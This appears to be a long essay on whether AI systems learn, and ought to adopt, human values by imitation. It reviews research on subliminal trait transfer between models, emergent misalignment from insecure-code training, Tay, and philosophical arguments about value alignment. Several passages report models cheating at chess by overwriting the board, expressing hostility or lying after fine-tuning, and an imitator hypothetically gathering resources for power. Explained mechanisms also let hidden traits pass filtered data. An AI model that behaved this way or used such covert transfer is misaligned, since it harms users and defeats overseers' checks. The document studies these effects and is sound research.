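Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead. A shopkeeper, for instance, might think no further than the next five years. An imitator might learn her way of planning without the limit, and still order the same stock as she did on every day in the records. But if it had more power than she ever had, it might do whatever would secure the shop for centuries, including gathering resources that other people need. Krueger presented this as a possibility and gave reasons to doubt it. People may base their decisions on information that the machine lacks, so it might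 learn something unlike planning. Small errors in the copy might be harmless, and engineers might be able to rule out systems that plan.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) replies that a good imitator would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let humanity die out. A machine that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training works to remove such differences.

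Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument as a claim about simplicity. "Achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first rule from cases where people happened to act optimally. They object that no human has ever acted optimally in the relevant sense, which would include taking over the world to be sure of success. A predictor must also account for all its data, and a rule that treats people as perfect planners in a few situations and as ordinary humans in the rest would be more complicated than one that treats them as ordinary humans throughout.

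This is convincing against the restated argument, but Krueger's shopkeeper doesn't need to be optimal. The faulty copy only has to lack a limit that never affected the recorded behaviour. Cohen and Hutter consider whether a learner might settle on a slightly wrong explanation, and answer that an advanced learner would correct it if a better one were close by. But training can make that correction only if the two explanations predict different data. Cohen and Hutter would probably reply that the records of millions of people do show the limit, since people retire, leave work early and neglect the distant future. With data that varied, the unlimited planner would make many wrong predictions. The danger is greatest when an imitator learns from a narrow set of decisions or faces a situation unlike any in its data, such as having total power over humanity. Nobody has records of what an ordinary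 person would do with that power.

Both sides accept that an imitator may need to reason from goals to actions to predict people who reason that way. To continue an email from someone setting up a computer factory, for example, it may have to work out what she would order next. Cohen and Hutter argue that this reasoning does not make the imitator want to build factories, much as a novelist can plan a burglary without wanting to commit one. In the terms used here, the imitator represents the goal but does not hold it. This distinction is less reassuring when software carries out whatever a model writes, because the email then goes to the supplier. But the plan would still be the kind a person would make, which is what Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction requires.

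Their argument also covers only systems that purely imitate. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that today's leading language models are also trained with rewards. Engineers usually add a penalty when the model's answers differ too much from those of the pretrained imitator, in the hope that the model will pursue rewards only in ways a person might. Cohen and colleagues argue that this penalty is unreliable when the imitator only predicts how a trusted person would act. An imitator that is unsure what people would do in an unfamiliar situation must assign some probability to strange behaviour, and a system trained for reward can exploit that uncertainty. So even if Krueger is wrong about pure imitation, a chatbot could still acquire goals from later reward training.

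## Number lists and insecure code: values learned from data that state none

The text used to pretrain language models is full of praise and blame, so it is not very surprising that the models pick up some of its values. Training data that contain no opinions are a harder test of step 4. Since 2025, researchers have further trained finished models on lists of numbers or on computer code, and found that this changed the models' answers about favourite animals or about how to treat other people.

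### The owl lover's numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the first kind of experiment in 2025 and called the effect *subliminal learning*. It has four stages:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the *teacher*, to love owls and think about them all the time.
2. They give the teacher a few numbers and ask it to continue the list.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
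4. The researchers train a second model, the *student*, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student never receives the instruction about owls.

MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), a news report on the version published in *Nature*, reports that with a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent without this training. Yet a list such as "654, 823, 571" has nothing to do with owls, and writing one seems as free of values as turning on a radio for no purpose.

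According to MeteoWeb, the numbers also passed dangerous tendencies from harmful teachers to their students, including calls for violence or crime. This happened even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

The effect depends heavily on the teacher and student starting out as the same model. In the original experiments, the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a student built on Alibaba's Qwen. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same pattern with a skill. They trained a teacher to count letters in a text, then trained students on its answers to unrelated requests. At best, a student built on the same model improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent accuracy. A student built on a different model scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as the 9.3 per cent scored by a control student whose teacher had not been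 trained to count.

### How a number can carry an owl

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a language model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers measured how the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's state, and how training shifts the student's:

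v_teacher = average of (*h* with the animal instruction − *h* with a neutral one)

v_student = average of (*h* in the student − *h* in the original model)

During training, the student's shift came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. For control students, whose teacher had a neutral instruction, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding v_student to the original model made it name the animal more often without any training. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed more than half the effect.

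A simplified example with invented figures shows how this could work. Suppose one direction in the model acts like a dial. Turning it up multiplies the odds of the answer "owl" by 7.4 and, by an accident of the model's development, multiplies the odds of the number 087 by 1.1. The instruction to love owls turns up the teacher's dial, so 087 appears slightly too often in its lists. Training pushes the student to reproduce that excess, which it can do most easily by turning up its own dial. A student that used to answer "owl" 12 per cent of the time will now do so about 50 per cent of the time. In a different model, the dial that affects 087 might not affect the answer "owl", so the same lists would not have this effect.

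This account also predicts which preferences will pass to students. When Blank and colleagues added the teacher's shift for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to the model, it did not start naming those animals, and students did not learn to prefer them from numbers. But a single direction doesn't explain everything. Dubiński and colleagues had students learn from unrelated text to imitate a small, randomly generated neural network. A single added direction could match the best student on familiar kinds of input, but it did much worse on inputs that fell between them.

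Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, removed the teacher. They generated random numbers and calculated how much training on each one would push a model towards naming, for example, the elephant as its favourite. Excluding some of the numbers from training changed the model's stated favourite. Their preliminary findings suggest that a model can acquire a preference even when nobody with that preference produced its training data.

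### The wolf and the prompt

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect owes more to a common shortcut in training than to anything general about learning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction, called an *adapter*:

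W = W₀ + (α/*r*)BA

W₀ is a table of original weights, α sets the strength of the correction, and *r* is the adapter's *rank*. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 64,000, so the adapter can change the model in far fewer ways than changing W₀ directly could.

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on 10,000 number lists from teacher models with a preference for various animals. For most animals that showed the effect, it was weak at low ranks, then grew stronger and faded as the rank increased. It disappeared under full fine-tuning. The original model's rate for "wolf" was 8.9 per cent. With Qwen's standard prompt in both training and testing, the student's rate was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, peaked at 50.4 per cent at rank 32, and fell to 22.0 per cent at rank 256.

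The prompt mattered at least as much as the rank. Qwen's standard prompt identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. The researchers also tried an empty prompt and one that called the model ChatGPT. The table gives the highest rate of "wolf" answers at any rank from 2 to 256.

| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
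| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| Empty | 2.6% | 19.1% | 19.9% |

The 13.1 per cent probably reflects the empty test prompt itself, not a weak remnant of the love of wolves, because students trained under the Qwen and ChatGPT prompts gave almost the same answers when the test prompt was empty. Using the same prompt in training and testing did not guarantee the effect. When both used the ChatGPT prompt, students of an owl-loving teacher never named the owl more than 1.5 per cent of the time.

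In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) challenged the argument about adapters. Nief and colleagues had used the same *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. Small adapters need larger steps, so the lowest-rank adapters had barely changed. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared, and the effect was strongest in the smallest adapters. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3 per cent of the time.

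With 500,000 lists, however, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Adding new lists worked much better than repeating a small set many times. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small set, but that with a large set it is simpler to learn what the lists have in common, which is the teacher's slight bias. A small adapter may have a similar effect because it leaves less room for memorising.

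This largely answers the claim that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, although Feng and colleagues reported each setup at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. Their figures therefore show how strong the effect can be, not how strong it would be in ordinary training. They also tested their students under the same default prompt as in training, so their results do not count against the finding that students often lost the preference when a few words in the prompt changed. That finding matters more for step 4, because a model that held the preference would not lose it after such a change.

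### Students of a teacher that hates cats

Even under the right prompt, it is unclear that the student learns a preference. A teacher instructed to love cats also has cats on its mind, and either fact could affect its numbers. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, separated the two by instructing some teachers to hate the animal instead. They then asked the students which animal they loved:

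| Student | Names a cat as an animal it loves |
|---|---|
| Original model | 8% |
| Teacher loved cats | 42% |
| Teacher hated cats | 39% |

Students of the cat-hating teacher said they loved cats almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. They seem to have learned that cats were important, but not whether cats were good or bad. Someone who saw only the usual experiment, in which the teachers love the animal, would think the students had come to share their teachers' value.

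The teacher's attitude did matter for some other subjects. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students of a teacher that hated it. For owls, the figures were 9 and 0 per cent. Subliminal learning can therefore transmit whether a teacher likes or dislikes something, but a student's answer about its favourite animal is not enough to show that this has happened.

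Students can also pick up only a vague version of a teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine, and that students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees.

### Cheating at chess

Naming a favourite animal has no consequences for a model, so Dubiński and colleagues also tested conduct. They used a chess task in which the opponent is so strong that a model can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. They adjusted a teacher model's internal state until it cheated in nearly every game, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained three student models on the results.

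The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games on average, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. To test whether training on any numbers would increase cheating, the researchers also trained control students on numbers from an unaltered teacher and from teachers with random alterations. These students cheated in at most 7.3 per cent of games.

This is better evidence for step 4 than a stated fondness for owls, because the students acted on the tendency over many moves without any instruction to cheat. But the original model already cheated sometimes, so the training strengthened an existing habit. The students also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible continuation, which contain more information than the numbers alone. The researchers tested the students on the same chess task that had shaped the teacher, so the result does not show that they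 would break rules elsewhere.

Subliminal learning has little direct bearing on what a machine learns from people, because no person shares a starting model with a machine. Someone who loves owls and types out random numbers may favour her birthday or her old telephone number, but there is no reason to think that learning those habits would make a language model love owls. Exceptions to the shared-model condition barely change this. In a related effect called *phantom transfer*, the teacher answers ordinary questions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this effect can pass between different models when the questions are broad enough, but Feng and colleagues report that people can often spot subtle traces of the preference by reading the answers.

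The effect matters more when models learn from other models, as chatbots increasingly do. If a company trains a new version of its model on answers from an old one, the new version might pick up some of the old one's traits, even if the company removes every answer that expresses a bad opinion. Those traits wouldn't have come from the people the company meant the model to imitate.

### Code with holes in it

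In the second kind of experiment, the data do have a recognisable fault, but it is a technical one. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*, and a later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), 6,000 users in the data asked for help with a Python programming task, and the assistant replied with code that an attacker could exploit. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them.

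Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained on these replies praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. In their main test, they ask a model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly or what it would wish for. Another model judges whether each answer is misaligned, which roughly means hostile or harmful.

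Betley and colleagues compared three sets of training data:

| What the user asked for | What the assistant wrote | Widespread misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Insecure code, without a warning | Yes |
| Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security | The same insecure code | No |

The second row shows that training on just any code does not have the same effect. In the third, the assistant's replies are identical to those in the first, but the model did not become hostile, so the code alone cannot explain the hostility. Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention makes the difference. An assistant that writes insecure code for a security teacher is being helpful, whereas one that secretly adds it to someone's shop website seems to wish them harm.

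Human learners draw similar distinctions. An apprentice who sees a mechanic quietly loosen the brakes on a customer's car may learn that customers don't matter, or at least that this mechanic thinks so. If the mechanic does it to prepare a car for a lesson on finding faults, the apprentice doesn't learn this, even though the mechanic's hands make the same movements. The apprentice learns about values from the conduct and its setting together, so a recording that showed only the brakes would leave out the difference between the two cases.

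### Why the request changes the lesson

A model trained only to predict words could respond to intention in much the same way as it guesses who wrote the letter about the oak tree. Further training may change which kind of writer it expects to imitate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the assistant it is imitating is helpful and not malicious. A malicious assistant would answer a request for ordinary code with insecure code 90 per cent of the time, and a helpful one would do so by mistake 5 per cent of the time. Each insecure reply then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.90/0.05, or 18. After three such replies, the odds are

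(1/999) × 18³ ≈ 5.8 to 1

in favour of malice. When the user asks for insecure code for a class, both kinds of assistant would provide it, perhaps 90 per cent of the time. Each reply multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.90, or 1, so they do not change however many examples the model sees.

A result on *inoculation prompting* fits this explanation. Dubiński and colleagues describe research in which Tan and colleagues found that telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant made it less misaligned on the usual questions afterwards. The instruction already accounts for the bad code, so the code is weaker evidence that assistants are malicious by nature.

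But intention does not fully explain what the model learns. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the third condition with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, it again gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. They then presented the same questions as preparation for a class, with a note that the answers were for legitimate purposes only, and the share of misaligned answers rose to 7.1 per cent. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero under the same wording, so the wording alone did not cause the rise. If the models had only learned that the teacher had a good reason, mentioning a class should have been especially unlikely to produce misaligned answers. GPT-4o showed the effect in only 0.3 per cent of its answers, so the effect may depend on the model.

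The hostility, like the love of wolves, depends heavily on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, misaligned answers to the ordinary questions stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. When the researchers told the models to format their answers like code, the rates rose to 25.0 and 43.3 per cent. The models seem to have learned to act as a hostile character when a prompt resembles the training data, which is closer to expressing a value than to holding one.

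### Malice or incompetence

The calculation with 18³ also left out the obvious possibility that the assistant means well but knows nothing about security. Such an assistant would write insecure code every time. A person who received this code from a colleague would usually suspect incompetence first. As with the tea drinker, behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extended the effect to wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these data sets caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. That fits the idea that models respond to apparent deceit, since someone who wanted to mislead a customer would avoid obvious errors. But honest experts make subtle errors too, and the difference was small.

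These experiments also contained no real intention for the models to discover. Researchers had assembled the replies, and no programmer was trying to harm the people asking for help, who were themselves part of the data. If the models acquired hostility, it came from a character that the examples suggested. This supports a weak form of step 4, because training on conduct can change how a machine treats people in situations the training never covered. It is also evidence against the idea that the machine must acquire the values of whoever produced the data.

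The experiments provide only an analogy for human behaviour. People usually write insecure code because they are hurried, tired or badly taught, and their messages and later corrections often make that clear. A closer test would use real code from people whose reasons the researchers knew, such as security teachers, careless beginners and saboteurs. If models trained on the beginners' mistakes became as hostile as those trained on the saboteurs' code, they would have learned a value the beginners never had.

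## The chatbot Tay: whether a machine ought to have the values people show

In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, then withdrew it within a day because of what it had learned from users. The company had built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and hoped talking with them would improve it. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft takes bot ‘Tay’ offline after offensive remarks* (2016), Tay learned by parroting comments and then composing its own replies from all its conversations. It soon began posting racist and sexist messages. Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune that Tay denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer.

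In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised and wrote that the tweets did not represent what Microsoft stood for. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported that users could tweet "repeat after me" and Tay would repeat whatever followed. Those tweets only repeated users' words, so they are no evidence that Tay had acquired anyone's values. The replies Tay composed itself are better evidence, but even they show only that it could express a value. It is also unclear whose values those replies expressed. BBC's *Tay* describes users who saw an opportunity and decided to feed the chatbot offensive material, and people who do that to see what will happen may not believe what they write.

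Tay is therefore a weak example of a machine learning values, but it is relevant to step 5, the claim that a machine ought to have the values people show in their behaviour. Nobody at Microsoft argued that Tay should keep its new habits because it had learned them from people. The company judged the tweets by principles it already had. If engineers need such principles to decide what a machine should learn from people, they cannot work out what it ought to value from imitation alone.

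### As honest as the average person

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) use Tay to illustrate such an argument. They call alignment *mimetic* if the machine imitates people's behaviour, preferences or statements about values. They call it *anchored* if engineers tie the machine's behaviour to things valuable for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness and health. Money does not qualify, because people value it for what it can get them.

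Honesty is their simplest example. An anchored machine would be honest except in familiar cases, such as when an armed madman asks where your spouse is. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person. If people misled each other in one conversation out of ten, so would the machine, and if they began to lie more often, a machine that kept learning from them would lie more often too.

Kim and colleagues object that mimetic alignment derives an "ought" from an "is". Their rule is that if a conclusion about what ought to be rests entirely on certain premises, at least one of them must also be about what ought to be. "Few people tell the truth" cannot, on its own, support "not telling the truth is ethical". The word "rests" is needed because logic does allow someone to infer from "few people tell the truth" that either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical, since an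 either-or statement is true whenever one half is. That conclusion mentions ethics, but the premise supports only the half about what people do.

Strictly speaking, a machine that copies people does not break the rule, because it draws no conclusion about what is right. People break it when they call the machine's conduct right *because* it matches ours. Kim and colleagues recognise this when they discuss the Moral Machine, a website where people from more than 180 countries gave over 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. They accept that researchers can use the answers to describe how people make such decisions, but they think the site's name implies more than that and that "Opinions about a Machine" would be more accurate.

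A vote does not settle which values a machine ought to have either. Kim and colleagues point out that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the right to vote. A machine that perfectly summarised the delegates' preferences would still have been wrong about who should vote.

### The polite wheelchair

Copying can also turn out well. Kim and colleagues describe a robot wheelchair, built by Collin Johnson and Benjamin Kuipers, that learned to move among pedestrians by watching them, and kept to the right because they did. Kim and colleagues say this worked because the people it watched behaved well. If it had learned on a crowded New York street, they suggest, it might have copied the jostling and become a "demon wheelchair". The good result depended on people choosing whom the wheelchair watched.

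Imitation works better in the wheelchair example than in the honesty example, because keeping right is no better than keeping left until other people do it. Where everyone kept left, keeping left would be considerate, and the wheelchair could learn this only by watching people. But most people think lying is wrong even where it is common.

Kim and colleagues allow for this with a *hybrid* approach, which takes its principles from ethics and the facts needed to apply them from observation. Under one of these principles, a generalisation test, an agent may act on a set of reasons only if he can rationally believe that he could still do so if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. His plan fails the test because if everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security and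 he could no longer get away with it.

A driver who pushes into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap may pass the test. In some countries, other drivers consider this acceptable and make room, so traffic keeps moving even though everyone does it. In other countries, drivers don't expect it. The machine would therefore have to study local opinion before it could know what to do. But local opinion matters because of the test, which the machine did not learn by watching traffic.

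The anchored approach depends on having good anchors, and not all ethicists accept this test or agree on how to apply it. A principle can also be too vague to use. Edelman and colleagues imagine a chatbot told to be helpful and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't settle whether the chatbot should help her pass by giving the answers, help her learn by refusing, or try to do some of both by explaining the ideas.

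### "Machines ought to have our values"

A defender of step 5 could add the missing premise that machines ought to have our values. If we value honesty, it would then follow that machines ought to value honesty. Kim and colleagues agree that the premise would allow this conclusion, but they have two objections to the premise.

First, Kim and colleagues cite research that most people cheat to a small but significant extent, which would do harm if machines copied it. Oddly, a faithful imitator would also have to forget its own cheating, because people who cheat tend to forget the details afterwards.

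The defender can answer that people cheat without valuing cheating. Like the unwilling addict, a cheat may disapprove of what he does, so perhaps machines ought to have only the values that people endorse. This is a better standard, but people tend to endorse what they do. According to research that Kim and colleagues also cite, people seldom do what they consciously believe is immoral, and instead describe it to themselves as something else. An employee who pads an expense claim might sincerely call it fair payment for working late.

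Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, raise the harder case of societies that have practised slavery and racism and openly condoned them. Many defenders of slavery presumably endorsed it, so a machine that adopted the values endorsed around it would have defended slavery too. Perhaps they would have changed their minds if they had thought more carefully or listened to the people they enslaved. But then the premise is that machines ought to have the values people *would* hold after thinking better, and what counts as thinking better is partly a question about what ought to be.

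Their second objection is that the premise is self-defeating, because people do not want to have the values they observe in others. This seems too strong. Someone can dislike many of her neighbours' values but share their concern for human life, and want machines to share it too. The objection works better against a machine that is supposed to copy every value people show. A father who often loses his temper may not want his daughter to learn that from him, and a machine that took on all his values would also take on his wish that nobody copy his temper.

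Engineers could keep bad behaviour out of the training data, as Tesla did when its labellers graded clips of driving. Kim and colleagues consider this reasonable. But the machine's norms then reflect the principles of whoever chose the data, and appealing to "human values" hides that choice. Kim and colleagues argue that the people who choose the data should state and defend their principles.

### Cruel kings and cruel teachers

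A more philosophical reply starts from step 1. If behaviour is never value-free, perhaps no accurate description of it is value-free either, and there would then be no gap between "is" and "ought" for an extra premise to bridge. The best support for this reply comes from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam's arguments in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), although he was not writing about imitation by machines.

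Philosophers call a word *thick* if it describes and evaluates at once. Putnam's example is "cruel". A historian who writes that a king was exceptionally cruel, or that his cruelty provoked a rebellion, makes a claim that evidence can support or refute. But a parent who calls a child's teacher very cruel is also criticising him, and need not add that he is a bad teacher. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives beauty, humour and health as other examples of thick concepts.

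Putnam argued that "cruel" can't be split into a description, "causes great suffering", and a separate expression of disapproval. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics but weren't usually cruel, and someone can be very cruel without causing any obvious pain, for example by leading a talented young person astray to stop the talent from developing. To apply the word to new cases, a speaker has to understand what people who use it object to. Anyone who avoided such words to stay neutral would therefore leave out some facts about what people do.

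If Putnam is right, Kim and colleagues' rule may be true but easy to satisfy. "The teacher was cruel to the boy" already contains the evaluation the rule requires, so it can support the conclusion that the teacher acted badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also seems to support this point, since it implies that even "she wants tea" depends on more than neutral observation.

Putnam argues strongly against treating facts and values as entirely separate, but his argument does not justify step 5. Calling the teacher cruel condemns him, whereas saying that he believes harsh punishment builds character reports what he values without judging it, and both his admirers and his critics could accept that report. If every action expresses a value, a complete description of human conduct will include many statements about what people value, but it will not follow that any of those people are right.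 An observer can likewise assume that the teacher's punishments serve his aims, and interpret him correctly, without sharing those aims.

Thick words can also reflect a community's mistakes. A slaveholder who called a slave "insolent" for answering back described what the man had done and condemned it in one word. A reader of his letters could learn to use the word as he did and still think "brave" more accurate. Putnam would not have objected to this, because he thought people could argue rationally about values and correct them. His view gives us reasons to discuss whether conduct is brave or insolent, but no reason to copy the conduct or the vocabulary.

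*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) draws the same distinction for engineers. It recommends that they keep describing a social pattern separate from endorsing it as a target for a machine, because social norms can encode exclusion, domination or harm. The distinction is easiest to see in data that contain no words. Kim and colleagues judged that pedestrians who kept right had behaved well, but a record of the pedestrians' positions shows only that they kept right.

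Language models learn from thick words, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the models may approximate the meanings of many such words. This could make a model good at recognising cruelty, a useful skill for a machine that ought to avoid it. But a bully also has to recognise which remarks are cruel, so a machine with this skill will not necessarily avoid cruelty.

### Six things to serve

Engineers who reject pure imitation still have to choose what a machine should aim at. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel compared six possible aims. The table shows how each would apply to a machine that runs errands for a smoker who wishes she could quit.

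| Target | What the machine would do for her |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Buy exactly what she asks for |
| Expressed intentions | Buy what she meant, even if she worded it badly |
| Revealed preferences | Buy cigarettes, because she usually does |
| Informed preferences | Buy what she would want if she were rational and well informed |
| Interests | Do what is best for her, which may mean buying no cigarettes |
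| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it |

Engineers can learn a person's revealed preferences from her conduct alone. To work out her informed preferences, they have to correct her choices. To work out her interests, they need an account of what is good for people, and her choices are an uncertain guide to that. Gabriel favoured values as the guide for a machine, partly because a moral principle can leave her free to direct the machine and still stop it from harming her or others. He also thought a machine could serve someone's interests and still act wrongly, for example by stealing for her.

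Gabriel asked engineers to look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than expecting them to discover the true moral theory. These might be human rights, which different traditions support for different reasons, or rules that people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. People might also choose the principles through discussion and voting. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gabriel and Keeling in 2025 still defended a fair process over a fixed set of human values. The participants would decide which conduct is acceptable, and observed behaviour would be one source of information about their interests and beliefs.

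But people can agree on a word without agreeing on what it requires. Gabriel himself discussed a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, many of which included fairness as a principle but with different interpretations of it. One person may think a hiring program is fair if it applies the same standard to everyone, while another may think it is unfair as long as the same groups keep losing out. Whoever writes the program has to pick an interpretation, and so makes much of the decision that was supposed to be settled through the fair process.

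### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues narrow the task by asking what each machine is for, which doesn't require a single ranking of everything humanity cares about. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a chatbot should meet the standards of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant admits when it is unsure what users want, leaves hard personal choices to them, and may refuse to help them hurt other people.

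Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that engineers already do something like this but describe it incorrectly. Raters usually judge chatbot answers by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so their choices are evidence about a standard, not about what they would enjoy. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted stories. Engineers should build it if they treat those answers as the target, but if they treat them as information about what users enjoy, they can also consider the copyright holders' objections and might even give the holders a veto.

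The standards would come from negotiation among everyone with a stake in the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that people may fail to agree. In that case, they suggest, engineers could use norms that people *would* agree to under fair conditions. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could run its own. For dangerous systems, they hope for at least minimal safety standards, and they expect people to agree on a few norms more easily than on how to weigh everybody's preferences against each other.

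*Position* (2026), a paper that urges developers to align AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, objects that negotiators may have bad values, which the procedure may then legitimize. Suppose a town's landlords, tenants and council all agree, with no foreigners present, that a letting program should turn foreigners away. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that foreigners have a stake too, and that fair standards need reasons nobody can reasonably reject. This answers the town example well, but somebody must then judge who has a stake and which objections are reasonable before the bargaining can count as fair. *Position* would instead set a moral floor that no agreement may go below, but this raises the same problem of who sets it.

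### Looking behind the slogan

Edelman and colleagues use more of what people express but are stricter about what counts as a value. They propose *thick models of value*, which record how a value guides someone's choices and what it is for, so that a program can distinguish it from a craving, a fashion or a slogan. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits a sentence's form but not its content.

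Their main example is *Moral Graph Elicitation*, a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. Participants considered how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion. If asked only for a preference, people might disagree about whether to tell her to have the baby. Instead, a language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer. Some who had favoured "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" said, on reflection, that they cared whether she could talk to trusted people with more life experience, or connect the decision to her own faith and conscience. Someone on the other side of the abortion debate could share those concerns.

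Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph to identify the values the group as a whole considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not chosen.

This method deals with two earlier problems. Participants state what they endorse, so researchers do not have to guess it from their conduct, and participants also give reasons that a bare preference leaves out. They decide which values count, but the researchers choose the format, which affects the answers. An interviewer who asks people to look past the Bible verse assumes that they do not value the verse itself, but a devout participant might say that obeying scripture is what she values. Edelman and colleagues would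 probably answer that she can say so in the interview and explain what obedience means to her.

A value can fit the format and still be wrong, just as a grammatical sentence can be false. After long reflection, a man might care about his family's honour for its own sake and believe that it requires him to control whom his daughters marry. The judgements about wisdom are supposed to catch such cases, but they do so only if enough other participants disagree with him. The fact that 89 per cent of a sample approved shows that people accepted the procedure, which is valuable in a democracy, but it does not show that the result was right. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations, so it is too early to know how well they would work in practice.

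### Learning what a group punishes

Values that engineers collect today may also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that training on raters' choices captures their preferences at one point in time, while users and society keep changing. A machine could instead keep learning each community's norms by noticing which behaviour its members punish.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They had a small Google model join two OpenAI models to debate difficult exam questions. The OpenAI models followed a secret rule, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, they withheld their reasoning and replied "No response." The researchers chose silly rules so that the newcomer could not already know them from its training.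 Real communities also have silly rules, including many about dress and greetings.

The newcomer largely failed to find the rule when it could learn only from a memory of its last ten debates, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. Even a much more capable model had great difficulty with only this kind of memory. Extra software that looked for a rule and edited the newcomer's replies helped considerably, but how much depended on the rule and on the model running the software.

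Wynn and colleagues then gave the established models meaningless habits alongside the real rule. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the models also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's software inferred that all four were compulsory. The better a model followed the real rule, the more of the useless habits it copied, and it kept copying them even when the researchers penalised this. Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues say children do this because they take the actions to be norms, and do it less when there is another explanation or when copying has drawbacks.

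The result suggests that current models are much better at copying what people do than at working out which parts of it a group cares about. But it comes from artificial rules and a community of two programs, and a silent refusal gives very little information, whereas human newcomers can usually ask someone or see other people make mistakes. Better software might therefore solve the problem.

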